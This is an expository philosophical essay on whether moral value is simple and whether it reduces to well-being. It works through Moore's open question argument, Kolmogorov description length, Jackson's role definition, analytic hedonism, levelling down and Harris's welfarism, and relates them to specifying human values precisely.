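# Whether moral value can be defined as well-being, and what that means for specifying human values

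## What would it mean for moral value to be simple?

Moral value is the goodness or badness of lives, events and whole states of the world. Axiology, the branch of philosophy that studies it, asks which things are good and how good they are. A very old answer is that exactly one kind of thing is good and that everything else matters only through it. In Plato's dialogue *Philebus*, Philebus thinks this good is pleasure, while Socrates thinks it is closer to thought and intelligence. Heathwood (2015) points out in *Monism and Pluralism about Value* that both believe in just one kind of good.

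Utilitarians, who hold that people should bring about as much good as they can, give an answer of the same form. They think only well-being, which is how well lives go for those who live them, is good in itself. If they are right, a theory of value seems to fit in one sentence: the world is better the more well-being it contains. That theory looks simple, but people who call value simple have meant at least three different things, and someone can be right about one and wrong about the others.

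### Good in itself, good for someone, and good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses a series of questions to show that explanations of why something is good have to stop at something that "just is" good. Helping people in need is good because they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them, but someone can still ask why pleasing them is good. Philosophers call the goodness of something that "just is" good intrinsic value. Instrumental value is the goodness a thing has because of what it leads to, and money is the standard example.

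Everyone agrees that many things are instrumentally good, so a claim that only one thing is good must be about intrinsic value. Heathwood narrows the dispute further, to goods whose value does not come from the value of anything they contain. A person's life can be good in itself for that person and still get its goodness from its parts, such as an hour of enjoyment.

A second distinction cuts across this one. "It's a good thing that the forest didn't burn down" is a remark about how things stand in the world, and it mentions nobody who benefits. Philosophers call this good *simpliciter*, or good, period. "It would be good for him to talk to her" is about one person's interests. Well-being, or welfare, is what is good in itself *for* someone in this way. The two can come apart. Health is good for John, but if John is a villain, one can consistently deny that his being healthy is a good thing,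 or even think it a bad one. (Neither notion has much to do with "that is a good knife" or "she did a good deed", which rate a tool and an action.)

Philosophers dispute how the two notions relate. On one view, good simpliciter is the sum of what is good for each individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) calls this view "agglomerative theory" and points out a problem with it, because a day in the sun can be bad for your tan line, yet nobody wants to add the interests of tan lines to the total. The view therefore needs a prior account of whose good counts. The English philosopher G. E. Moore went in the opposite direction and suggested that calling something "good for me" can only mean that my having it is good simpliciter. Thomas Hobbes, on Heathwood's reading, rejected good simpliciter. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, kept both notions and apparently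 thought neither could be defined in terms of the other.

Welfarism is the view that how good a state of affairs is depends only on the well-being in it. It leaves open how to combine different people's well-being into an overall judgment. The obvious method is to add it up, but a welfarist might also care how evenly it is distributed. Heathwood would count anyone who thinks equality is good in itself as believing in more than one good, so "only well-being matters" may not imply "only one thing matters".

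Ethical properties supervene on other properties if two things cannot differ ethically without also differing in some other way. *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second act to be right if it matches this one in the amount taken, the method, the trust customers placed in the manager and every consequence.

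Moore (1922) gave an early and demanding version of the idea in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*. He defined a kind of value as intrinsic if a thing's having it "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". Two exactly similar things must therefore have the same amount of it, whatever their surroundings. Moore contrasted this with a theory on which "better" means "favoured by evolution". Which type evolution favours is an objective matter, but under other natural laws the losing type would have won, so this kind of betterness is not intrinsic.

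Supervenience describes a pattern without explaining it, and it does not imply that moral value is simple. In its strong form, which holds across all possible worlds, it implies that there is a single correct table listing every possible state of affairs and its value. This is compatible with a one-line rule that generates the whole table, but also with values that follow no pattern at all.

### Three senses of "simple"

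In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore compared goodness with the colour yellow. We can define a horse by listing its parts and saying how they fit together. We can even describe a chimaera to someone who has never heard of one, because it is made of parts of lions, goats and snakes, which are familiar. We can't do this for yellow, because it has no parts. Moore held that goodness is simple in the same way, and that this is why all attempts to define it fail. A property that is simple in this sense may still belong to many different things, and those things may be hard to identify.

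Monism about value is the view that exactly one kind of thing is good in itself, and pluralism is the view that several are. The best-known monist view is hedonism about value, which holds that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. W. D. Ross, a pluralist, listed four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, innocent pleasure, and the allotment of pleasure and pain according to merit. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore, also a pluralist, put personal affection and the appreciation of beauty far above everything else. He allowed that beauty nobody sees has some very small value.

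It can be hard to tell whether a theory recognizes one basic value or several. Heathwood argues that a theorist could list many worthwhile aims and still be a monist, if every item is good for the same reason, such as being an aim that a rational person would have. John Stuart Mill is also hard to classify. He thought happiness was the only thing of value, but that higher and lower pleasures contribute to it differently. One can read him as a pluralist or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in one passage, as a monist whose single value, happiness, is "a complicated sort of thing".

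**A short exact description.** Computer scientists have a measure of simplicity that ignores both parts and lists. The description length of a thing, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it. Write U for the machine that runs the programs and ℓ(p) for the length of a program p in binary digits (bits). Then, in the form that *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) gives,

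K_U(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }.

The first million digits of pi look random, and writing them out takes about 3.3 million bits. But as *Randomness*, an exposition of these ideas, points out, a short routine can calculate pi to any number of digits. A complete description needs only that routine and about 20 more bits to specify where it stops.

Almost every possible record of a million coin tosses, written as ones and zeros, has no description much shorter than itself. Each program produces at most one record, and there are far fewer short programs than million-bit records. Fewer than one record in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record. *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) states as a lemma the general result that almost all finite strings are incompressible.

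A description of moral value would be a program that takes in a full account of any state of affairs and returns how good it is. Value is simple in this sense if some short program does this correctly in every case.

### What description length can and cannot settle

The measure depends on the choice of language, but only within limits. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most c for every x. The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates from one language to the other. It hardly matters for a very long object but can matter a great deal for a short one, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice c can be arbitrarily large. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes a remark by Kolmogorov that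 he expected reasonable languages to disagree by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. This is a problem for value because there is only one object to describe, so a language can be designed around it. Anyone could invent a language with a one-letter command that means "return the true value of this state of affairs". Value would then have a one-letter description, but nobody would have learned anything about it. A claim that value has a short description therefore means little unless the language is specified and does not already have the answer built in.

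The other limit is that no program can compute description length in general. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to run all the shorter candidates, but some never stop, and there is no general method for telling which. Any program that works gives an upper bound, which people can lower by finding a shorter one. A short program that gives the right answers could therefore prove in principle that value is simple, if people could agree on which answers are right. The failure of every short formula so far is some evidence that value is complex, but it isn't proof, because a better formula might still turn up.

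The thesis that human values have a long description is called "complexity of value". The LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, from an online community that discusses reasoning and AI, states it as a claim about Kolmogorov complexity. In support, it reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, friendship, freedom, beauty, and "adventure and novelty".

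That is decent evidence for pluralism, but weaker evidence that value has a long description, since the whole list fits in a short paragraph. If value does have a long description, most of the length must come from specifying what words like "friendship" and "freedom" refer to and how much each item weighs against the rest. The thesis is also about what people value, which may differ from what is good. The LessWrong Wiki concedes that perhaps only some of our values matter morally, and that perhaps those form a tractable subset.

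Moore's theory shows that the number of goods is a poor guide to how long a description of value must be. He thought that loving something good for its own sake is a further good. So if Anna's enjoyment of a painting is good, then Ben's admiration of her enjoyment is good, and so is Carla's admiration of Ben's, without end. A one-sentence rule therefore produces an infinite list of goods. Another of his principles can make the description much longer than the list of goods. He held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, so that enjoying beauty that really exists is worth more than the enjoyment and the beauty taken separately. Ten goods can be combined in 1,013 ways, counting every combination of two or more. In the worst case, each combination needs its own correction, and describing the value of ten goods takes a table of over a thousand entries.

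The table below sets three views against the three senses.

| View | Is goodness a property without parts? | Is only one kind of thing good? | Does value have a short exact description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore in 1903 | Yes | No | Open: it depends on what it takes to describe affection and beauty |
| Hedonism about value | Hedonists can answer either way | Yes, pleasure | Only if pleasure has one |
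| Ten goods, each easy to measure, with fixed weights | Either answer fits | No | Yes |

The hedonist's row tends to surprise people. Hedonism has the shortest possible list, but it still makes value complex if calculating a brain's pleasure from the physical facts takes a very long program. The imaginary list of ten could need a shorter program, provided that each of its measures is short and the goods do not interact much. Nobody has a list like this that anyone else finds believable.

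The senses are logically independent, but they may influence one another in practice. Moore suspected that philosophers who identify goodness with a natural property almost always choose a single one, such as pleasure or evolutionary fitness, and that this mistaken identification then leads them into monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) treats this as a not implausible guess about how philosophers behave, which is not an argument that monism is false.

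### Defining "good" and saying what is good

Moore held that goodness is indefinable, yet he wrote at length about what is good. He resolved the apparent conflict by distinguishing the adjective "good" from *the good*, meaning whatever the adjective applies to. He thought the adjective had no definition, but that the good could be defined in the sense that one could say correctly which things are good. He described helping to do so as his main object. Similarly, saying that oranges are yellow does not imply that "orange" means "yellow" or that nothing else is yellow.

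The same distinction separates two claims about well-being that are easily confused. One is a definition, on which calling a state of affairs good *just means* that it contains more welfare than its opposite. The other is the substantive claim that well-being is the only thing good in itself. Suppose someone thinks that a beautiful planet with no minds on it has some value. If the definition is correct, she has contradicted herself, perhaps without noticing. If only the substantive claim is correct, she understands the word "good" but has a false belief about which things are good. We therefore test the definition by checking whether it fits what people mean by "good", and the substantive claim by considering possible counterexamples like her planet.

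A person can also simply stipulate that by "value" they will mean well-being, just as Moore could have stipulated that by "good" he would mean a table. Such a definition can be useful. Because it only sets how the person will use a word, it cannot be false, but it also does not show that value in the new sense is what anyone should care about.

The substantive claim is the one that matters for specifying value exactly. A person can write a specification without analysing the word "good", as long as they can say correctly which states of affairs are good and how good each one is. Moore's thesis that goodness has no parts, even if it is true, doesn't prevent this.

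The sentence "Value is total well-being" is only 25 characters long, or 200 bits at eight bits per character, but no computer could run it as a specification of value. Somebody would first have to write the part of the program that takes in a state of affairs, finds the beings in it whose lives can go well or badly, and works out how well each life is going. The length of that part counts towards the length of the specification. People who read the sentence hardly notice that this part is missing, because they already have some grasp of what it is for a life to go well. So even if the sentence is true, its shortness does not show that value has a short specification.

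## Is goodness a simple property that cannot be defined?

Moore would have objected to "Value is total well-being" before anyone tried to write the missing part of the program. He thought the sentence must be false as a definition of goodness, because goodness has no parts and so cannot be defined. Later philosophers found serious faults in his argument for this, and some concluded that goodness can be defined, though their definitions are not always short.

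### Horses and yellow

Moore called goodness indefinable because he thought nobody could break it down into parts, as we can a horse. We could think about a horse by thinking only of its parts and their arrangement, and still tell it from a donkey, but he thought nothing could stand in for goodness in this way. He agreed in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* that the word "good" can be defined, in the sense that anyone can find out how English speakers use it or look up its German translation.

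In his comparison with yellow, Moore pointed out that physicists can identify which vibrations of light make a normal eye see yellow. He said those vibrations are not what we mean by "yellow", and that nobody would have discovered them without noticing the colour first. Perhaps all good things likewise share some further property, such as being pleasant. Moore accused many philosophers of thinking that if they found what goes along with goodness, they would also know what goodness *is*. He called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy.

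Moore didn't much care about the name "naturalistic fallacy", and he thought people could make the same mistake outside ethics. Someone would make it, for example, by defining pleasure as the sensation of red and then deducing that pleasure is a colour. Moore also thought pleasure was as indefinable as goodness. We can say that it is in the mind and that it causes desire, but these are facts about how it relates to other things. So on his view, even a hedonist who managed to define goodness as pleasure would only have reached another property without parts.

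### The open question argument

Moore tested a definition by asking whether the thing it describes is good. The example he worked through was "good means what we desire to desire". Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, traces this definition to a paper that Bertrand Russell read in 1897 to the Apostles, a secret society at Cambridge, which is presumably why Moore did not name him. Pigden's reconstruction of the argument has three premises and two conclusions. For "good means pleasant" it goes like this:

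1. "Are pleasant things good?" is an open question. People can understand every word of it and still doubt that the answer is yes.
2. If two expressions mean the same thing, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant". (From 1 and 2.)
4. The meaning of a word for a property is the property it stands for, so two such words with different meanings stand for different properties.
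5. So goodness is not pleasantness. (From 3 and 4.)

"Are bachelors unmarried?" is not open in this sense, because anyone who understands it knows the answer. To show that goodness has no definition, Moore needed the corresponding question to be open for every other proposed definition too. He expected readers who tested one definition after another to find the question open each time. He also considered whether "good" might mean nothing, but argued that everybody understands the question "Is this good?". He therefore concluded that goodness is simple.

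But the experiment only covers definitions that someone has thought of and that a reader can hold in mind, and nearly all of those are short. If the correct definition of "good" filled a thousand pages, every short definition would leave something out, and the question would stay open each time even though goodness was not simple.

Pigden separates this from an older argument, which Moore took from Sidgwick. If "good" means "pleasant", then "Pleasure is good" amounts to "Pleasure is pleasant", which gives nobody a reason to pursue pleasure. A hedonist therefore can't make hedonism true by definition and also use it as advice. Naturalists identify goodness with some property of the natural world, such as pleasantness. Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy*, similarly thought Moore had shown some of them to be inconsistent without disproving naturalism.

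Moore said that none of this refutes Jeremy Bentham's claim that the greatest happiness is the proper end of action. Bentham would only need a different reason for it.

### Where the argument breaks down

In *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), William Frankena accused Moore of begging the question. Treating two properties as one is a mistake only if there are two, and a hedonist who defines goodness as pleasantness thinks there is one. Moore may say that she can't see a quality the rest of us can see, and she may reply that he is imagining it. Calling either view a fallacy doesn't settle whether the quality exists.

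Pigden denies that the open question argument begs the question. That seems right, because its first premise is about whether a question seems open to people who understand it, and a hedonist can check this before deciding whether goodness and pleasure are one property or two. Frankena's complaint is a stronger objection to the label "fallacy", which Moore applied to his opponents' view as if the matter were already settled.

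The premise that sameness of meaning is always evident causes more trouble. It implies that if an analysis of a concept is correct, every competent speaker can already see that it is, so it teaches them nothing. If an analysis does teach them something, it wasn't evident and must therefore be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis, and it was awkward for Moore, who spent much of his career analysing concepts.

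We can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the premise that a correct definition must be obvious to anyone who understands the word. A child can tell circles from ovals for years before she learns that a circle consists of all the points on a flat surface at one distance from a centre. The definition is new to her, but it describes the property she was already using to tell them apart. A correct definition of "good" could be informative in the same way. In 1989 the philosopher David Lewis defended a version of the definition that Moore had attacked, on which value is what we would desire to desire under ideal conditions.

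Pigden thinks that a weaker argument survives. If some competent speakers can conceive of something as pleasant but not good, this is evidence, though not proof, that "pleasant" and "good" differ in meaning. He argues against Lewis by imagining what Martin Luther would have said about taking the desires of sinful human beings as a guide to the good. Luther may have been wrong about human nature, but he doesn't seem to contradict himself.

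This version can be used against only one definition at a time, so it gives no support to the claim that goodness cannot be defined at all. It counts against "good means pleasant", since many competent English speakers see nothing good in a torturer's enjoyment. Similarly, the example of the beautiful planet with no minds on it counts against "good means containing well-being".

### Water, H2O and Moral Twin Earth

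Even if "good" and "pleasant" differ in meaning, they might still refer to the same property. Moore did not allow for this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. People who had never heard of hydrogen understood the word "water", but they could not have learned what water is made of by thinking about the word. Chemists found out by investigating. From the 1970s on, philosophers suggested that we might find out what goodness is in a similar way.

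Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, known as the Cornell realists, built a theory of ethics on this idea. Boyd held that a word refers to the property that regulates its use over time in a way that tends to make what people say with it more accurate. For "good" he proposed a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, love and cooperation, and the mechanisms that make them support one another. He compared such clusters to biological species, which also lack a neat definition. On this account, goodness has parts, probably many.

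Sturgeon did not think that a naturalist has to be able to say in non-moral words which property goodness is. That may be a reasonable position about what exists, but it would not help anyone trying to write a specification of value, because they need those words.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that "good" does not refer in the way "water" does. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ, and the inhabitants call it "water". Most people judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, so we do not contradict them when they call XYZ "water" and we deny that it is water.

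On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to judge actions and decide what to do, but a different property regulates their use of the words. Suppose our use tracks the consequences of actions. The Twin Earthlings are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy, and their use tracks duties that hold whatever the consequences. An Earthling calls it right to break a promise to prevent a greater harm, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't right. If Boyd's theory is correct, they mean different things by "right" and don't disagree, like the people with the two liquids. Horgan and Timmons expected us to judge that they do disagree.

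Most of us probably do judge this, but Janice Dowell has questioned how much that judgment shows. When we judge that XYZ isn't water, we are using our own word, and our competence with it makes the judgment good evidence of what the word means. But none of us speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth, so our hunch about how to translate its word "right" is much weaker evidence, too weak to refute a theory of how words refer.

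A naturalist can also say that the two speakers disagree about what to do, even if their words pick out different properties. This is a good answer, but it exposes a weakness. According to *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015), the most influential defences of Moore rely on the difficulty naturalists have in explaining the practical role of ethical concepts. Someone can learn that an act has the property that regulates our use of "right" and still wonder whether to do it, even though asking "Is it right?" was supposed to help her decide.

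### Jackson's definition by role

Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), proposed that we pick out goodness by its role, much as Urbain Le Verrier picked out Neptune. In 1846 Le Verrier worked out that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. He could refer to it as whatever planet was doing this, and astronomers then found it where he told them to look.

The role comes from what he calls folk morality, the moral opinions that ordinary people share. Some of these are about kinds of action, such as that hurting people for fun is wrong. Others connect moral ideas with one another, or with behaviour: people who judge an act right usually have some inclination to do it. We revise these opinions when we notice conflicts among them. Mature folk morality is where we would end up after all the revising. Imagine it as one enormous sentence, M(good, right, fair, …), and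 then replace every moral word with a variable:

M(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Once its moral words are removed, the theory becomes a sentence with a pattern of places for properties to fill. If exactly one set of properties makes that sentence true, goodness is the property that fills the place left by "good". Jackson can say that the question "But is that property good?" feels open because our moral opinions have not matured yet and nobody could see at a glance what such a large theory implies.

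He also had an argument that goodness must be a descriptive property, one that we could in principle specify without moral words. Imagine a complete descriptive account of every possible good situation, and call these accounts D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. Because value supervenes on descriptive facts, only good situations fit these accounts. So a situation is good if and only if

D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

is true of it. Jackson held that properties which necessarily belong to exactly the same things are the same property, which makes goodness the property of fitting this disjunction.

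The disjunction consists of the good situations in the table of all possible situations and their values, and it may be infinitely long. Even if situations could differ in only 30 yes-or-no respects, there would be 2³⁰ of them, about 1.07 billion. A list marking each one as good or not good would take 134 megabytes. We could hardly shorten the list unless goodness followed some pattern, and neither supervenience nor Jackson's argument settles whether it does.

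In his blog post *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about reasoning and AI, proposes an explanation of the open question that fits this picture. He thinks we value truth, happiness, freedom, humour and many other things, and that our brains attach the label "good" to the overall verdict. In his view, any rule that mentions only some of these values has counterexamples, so we suppose that goodness must be something beyond all of them, when it is only their sum. If he is right, Moore's questions stay open because goodness has a very long definition, and Moore mistook this for its having none. Yudkowsky doesn't prove that the sum leaves nothing out, but his account is a viable alternative to Moore's explanation of the same evidence.

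A commenter called Richard replied to Yudkowsky with a case much like Moral Twin Earth. Bob says that abortion is wrong, and Sally says it isn't. If "wrong" refers to Bob's norms when he uses it and to Sally's when she does, they could both be right and would have nothing to argue about. Jackson avoids this by assuming that everyone's moral opinions would converge as they matured. He accepts that if they would not, different groups would be talking about different properties. Nobody knows whether they would converge, which is partly an empirical question.

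### Could goodness have no pattern at all?

John McDowell suggested in 1981 that the things an evaluative word applies to may have nothing in common that we can express in neutral terms. Giving a stranger a lift can be kind, and so can keeping quiet, or telling a friend something she doesn't want to hear. Someone who didn't understand why we call things kind might study thousands of examples, described only in neutral terms, and still be unable to recognize a new one. Philosophers call concepts like this shapeless. If goodness is shapeless, the items in Jackson's long disjunction follow no rule that we can state in neutral terms.

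Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in 2000 that nobody could learn such a word. Children hear a limited number of examples and then apply the word to new cases, mostly as other people do. Something in the examples must guide them. If the descriptive facts formed no pattern, the examples would help with the next case no more than past coin tosses help predict the next toss.

A defender of McDowell can say that there is a pattern, but that only people with a certain sensibility can see it. Once children learn to care about the right things, kind acts look alike to them. That may well be true, but a child's judgment still depends on the descriptive facts of the case and on what is going on in her head, so in principle a program could reproduce it by simulating her. The program would copy her mistakes too, but it would still show that her use of the word has a finite description.

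The argument from learning does not show that this description is short. A baby soon learns to recognise her mother's face because she is born with a brain that is good at recognising faces. Programmers found it extremely hard to write out the rule for a machine without such a brain. How easily people learn a word depends on how much they need to add to what they already have, and they may already have most of the description.

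### Pleasure as goodness that we feel

In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Sharon Hewitt (2008) accepted the principle behind Moore's test and argued that one definition passes it. Hewitt, who now publishes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette and calls her view analytic hedonism, holds that all pleasant experiences share a felt quality, and that intrinsic goodness is this quality. She thinks we get the concept of goodness from having these experiences, much as we get our concept of phenomenal redness from seeing red. On her view, we don't have to infer that our own pleasure is good, because we are directly acquainted with its goodness while we feel it. This lets her explain how people could discover objective moral truth, a problem that troubles many who believe in it.

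The question "Is pleasure good?" sounds open, and Hewitt gives several reasons why it might do so even if the definition is correct. "Good" often means good on balance, and a pleasure can have bad effects, as when a child drinks a whole bottle of cough medicine because it tastes pleasant. When we call a torturer's pleasure bad, we are thinking about his victim and his awful character, and hardly at all about how the pleasure feels. Someone who grew up on sermons against pleasure may feel bad whenever she thinks about it and mistake that feeling for a fact about pleasure.

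To set these distractions aside, Hewitt asks readers to consider the claim that all pleasant experiences are "intrinsically, unqualifiedly bad", which she thinks is plausibly incoherent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard would call it crazy but coherent, as he does the view of a man, invented by Philippa Foot, who insists that clasping one's hands is good for no further reason. Hewitt replies that if someone called pain unqualifiedly good, we would not know what he meant by "good", unless he was merely expressing approval.

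Readers will differ about that, but Hewitt's definition needs more. If being intrinsically good just is feeling pleasant, then it should be incoherent to say that knowledge has some value in itself, apart from how it feels to have it. Yet that claim sounds like an ordinary philosophical opinion, and Hewitt leaves open whether it is coherent. She says people hold it because the thought of knowledge gives them a good feeling and they attribute the goodness to the knowledge, as they may attribute the green of their experience to the grass. This could explain how the mistake arises, if it is one, but it gives a pluralist who doesn't already accept the definition no reason to think it is a mistake.

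Sharon Street and Christine Korsgaard raise a different objection. They hold that the badness of pain depends on our attitude to it. Korsgaard points out that lying down can help even though the sensations stay the same. Rawlette later answered that pain normally combines a bodily sensation with a feeling of badness, and that the two can be separated. Some people on morphine, for example, still feel the sensation but no longer mind it. She also describes the work of Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could not feel pain in their hands and feet. Patients could tell from the signals when they were harming themselves but carried on regardless, and a colleague concluded that the signal would have to hurt to stop them.

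These cases are good evidence that ordinary pain includes something besides the bodily sensation, and that a neutral warning doesn't replace it. They don't show whether the extra element is a feeling that is bad in itself or a felt urge to make the sensation stop, so Street could accept everything Brand observed.

### What simplicity would leave undescribed

Analytic hedonism is closer to Moore's view than its name suggests. Hewitt agrees with him that nobody can define goodness in non-normative terms. She thinks pleasantness is already normative, and that an accurate description of it has to use the word "good". She doesn't divide goodness into parts, so she too treats it as a lot like the color yellow. She also quotes Moore's later admission that his "supposed proofs" were "certainly fallacious", though his conclusion could still be true.

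Even if goodness is a simple property with no parts, a description that picks out good things could still be long, as the example of yellow shows. A sodium lamp looks yellow because it gives off light of almost a single wavelength. A patch on a television screen can look much the same while giving off only red and green light. The two have little in common physically except their effect on the colour-sensitive cells of the human eye. So a program that picks out yellow-looking things from a physical description of the world has to include an account of the eye, which makes it fairly long even if yellow itself is simple.

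A program that picks out good things could be much longer for the same kind of reason. On Hewitt's theory, it would still have to measure pleasure, and experiencing pleasure ourselves helps us very little with that. A person who enjoys a piece of music knows that the experience feels good without knowing anything about how her brain produces it.

Even if goodness were easy to define, we might have just as much left to describe. Coffey argued in *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness* (2014) that "good" always expresses a relation to some goal. A parking space or a route to work is good because of how it relates to something people are trying to do, and he thinks moral goodness has the same structure. He denies that anything is good for its own sake. If he is right, Moore was wrong that "good" cannot be defined, and the definition fits on one line. Anyone specifying value would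 still have to say which goals count and how much each one matters, and the definition puts no limit on how long that would take.

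## Is well-being the only thing that is good in itself?

Whatever the word "good" means, we still have to work out which things are good. Welfarists answer that only well-being is good in itself. Hardly anyone doubts that well-being is good, so the dispute is over whether anything else is.

### Sidgwick's argument from conscious life

Welfarists still build on Sidgwick's argument in *Methods of Ethics*. He asked readers to take something they value, such as knowledge or freedom, and separate it in thought from the experiences that accompany it or result from it. When he reflected calmly on what was left, he could justify its importance only by its tendency to make sentient beings happy.

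He then compared this result with what people ordinarily praise. They are most impressed by knowledge when it proves useful, and when his contemporaries quarrelled over vivisection, both sides argued about its benefits and harms. He thought it paradoxical to call any degree of freedom desirable if we were certain it did nothing for the general happiness. Virtue is a harder case, because so much moral talk encourages it. But people sometimes cultivate virtue to the point of fanaticism, and Sidgwick expected us to agree that the effects on happiness determine when they have gone too far.

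Sidgwick was a hedonist, but a welfarist need not be one. Sidgwick himself treated "only pleasure is good" as a further step beyond "only desirable consciousness is good".

Sidgwick admitted that several cultivated people judged knowledge and art to be ends in themselves. He argued that people who care only about being happy tend to be less happy, because many pleasures, including those of affection, come only to people who want something else. Utilitarians therefore have a reason to encourage the love of truth and virtue for their own sakes. If Sidgwick is right, we should expect many people to sincerely value these things even if only happiness is good. Their sincerity does little to settle whether he is right, because pluralists would expect it too.

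Sidgwick also challenged pluralists to say how much truth is worth compared with beauty, and how much pain it would be worth enduring for either. He had looked for a systematic answer and found none. The challenge matters to anyone trying to write values into a program, because a program needs numbers. But goods can be real even if we don't know how to weigh them against each other, and hedonists have a similar problem, since they have to weigh a long, mild pleasure against a short, intense one.

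### Levelling down

Many people think it is bad in itself that some people are much worse off than others. Suppose half of a population can see and half is blind, and the sighted have a well-being of 10 each and the blind 4. Then a disease blinds the sighted, and everybody has 4. Anyone who values equality for itself has to say the world is now better in one respect, though nobody has gained. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

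An egalitarian can accept the implication by saying that one of the disease's many effects was good, without welcoming the disease itself. To show that she is wrong, her critic needs a general principle, such as that nothing is good unless it is good for someone. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, describes a narrow and a wide reading of this principle. On the narrow reading, something is good only if it makes a particular person's life better than it would otherwise have been. This rules out equality as a good, but it also rules out too much else. If a couple wait a year and have a healthy child instead of a different child with a painful illness, no particular person is better off than he or she would have been, yet most of us think it was better to wait.

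On the wide reading, a good only has to be a state of some person or make someone's life good. The healthy child's happiness meets this condition, but equality doesn't, because it is a relation between people. So welfarists should prefer the wide reading, but an egalitarian has little reason to accept it, since accepting it comes close to assuming that she is wrong.

Parfit also pointed out that we can favour the worst off without valuing equality. A prioritarian gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. If she adds up the square roots of people's well-being, raising someone from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to the total, while raising someone from 10 to 11 adds 0.15. She is still a welfarist, and she sees nothing good in the disease.

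### Does Harris define value or assume a view of it?

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, gave welfarism its best-known recent popular defence in his book *The Moral Landscape*. He claims that morality concerns the well-being of conscious creatures. He pictures a landscape whose peaks represent the greatest flourishing and whose valleys represent the deepest misery. Because the laws of nature determine which experiences are possible, there are facts about what increases or reduces well-being, and Harris takes these to be the moral facts.

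Critics accused Harris of assuming what he needed to prove. In *Facts & Values*, Harris (2024) replies that every field starts from something it cannot justify. Scientists rely on logic and evidence, and doctors value health. Physicists define their subject as the behaviour of matter and energy, so they can tell a creationist who wants a physics that matches Genesis that he is not doing physics. Harris thinks we can similarly dismiss a morality that has nothing to do with well-being. He adds that nobody can coherently doubt that the worst possible misery for everyone is bad.

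Harris sometimes treats the claim that value is well-being as a definition and sometimes as a substantive view that could be wrong. He stipulates how to use a word when he calls it legitimate to define "morality" in terms of well-being, but he also says that he has yet to meet a credible exception to his claim, which implies that there could be one. The comparison with physics supports only the stipulation. Physicists who accept the definition of their subject can still disagree about what matter is like. Harris's definition of morality, however, settles the dispute between welfarists and pluralists in advance, although pluralists could continue it using another word.

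The other examples do not establish his claim that only well-being is good in itself. Medicine would make no sense if nobody valued health, but a doctor can consistently think that other things are worth having too. If universal misery is bad, then well-being matters, which pluralists already believe.

Harris argues that *only* well-being matters. He imagines a box containing everything that could never affect any conscious being's experience. He thinks these would be, by definition, the least valuable things in the universe, and that anyone who claims to care about them is pretending. The claim about pretending is doubtful. An astronomer may want her theory about a distant galaxy to be true even if she is sure that nobody will ever find out, and she doesn't seem to be pretending.

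He also wants a definition of well-being "capacious enough to absorb everything we can, in fact, care about". This protects him from counterexamples, because whatever people turn out to care about becomes part of well-being. It also makes the definition as long as a list of everything people can care about.

### Keeping well-being fixed

We can look for other goods by keeping well-being fixed and changing something else. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, recommends imagining a world with as little freedom as possible, and a switch that would increase freedom without changing anyone's well-being. If there is any moral pressure to flip the switch, freedom matters in itself. Campbell, a welfarist, thinks there is none. Moore, Ross and the economist Amartya Sen all proposed cases in which something other than well-being seems to matter.

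**Unseen beauty.** Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore disagreed in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and then the ugliest, "simply one heap of filth", with nobody ever seeing either. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better.

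A welfarist can reply that readers don't really imagine worlds that nobody sees. They picture the filth and feel disgusted. This is a reasonable suspicion, and by 1912, in his book *Ethics*, Moore seems to have thought that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling. The disagreement would rarely affect a decision. Even in 1903, Moore thought that in any actual choice, some effects on conscious beings should come before mere beauty. A powerful agent that maximised well-being alone would be indifferent between Moore's worlds only if its choice made no difference to any mind.

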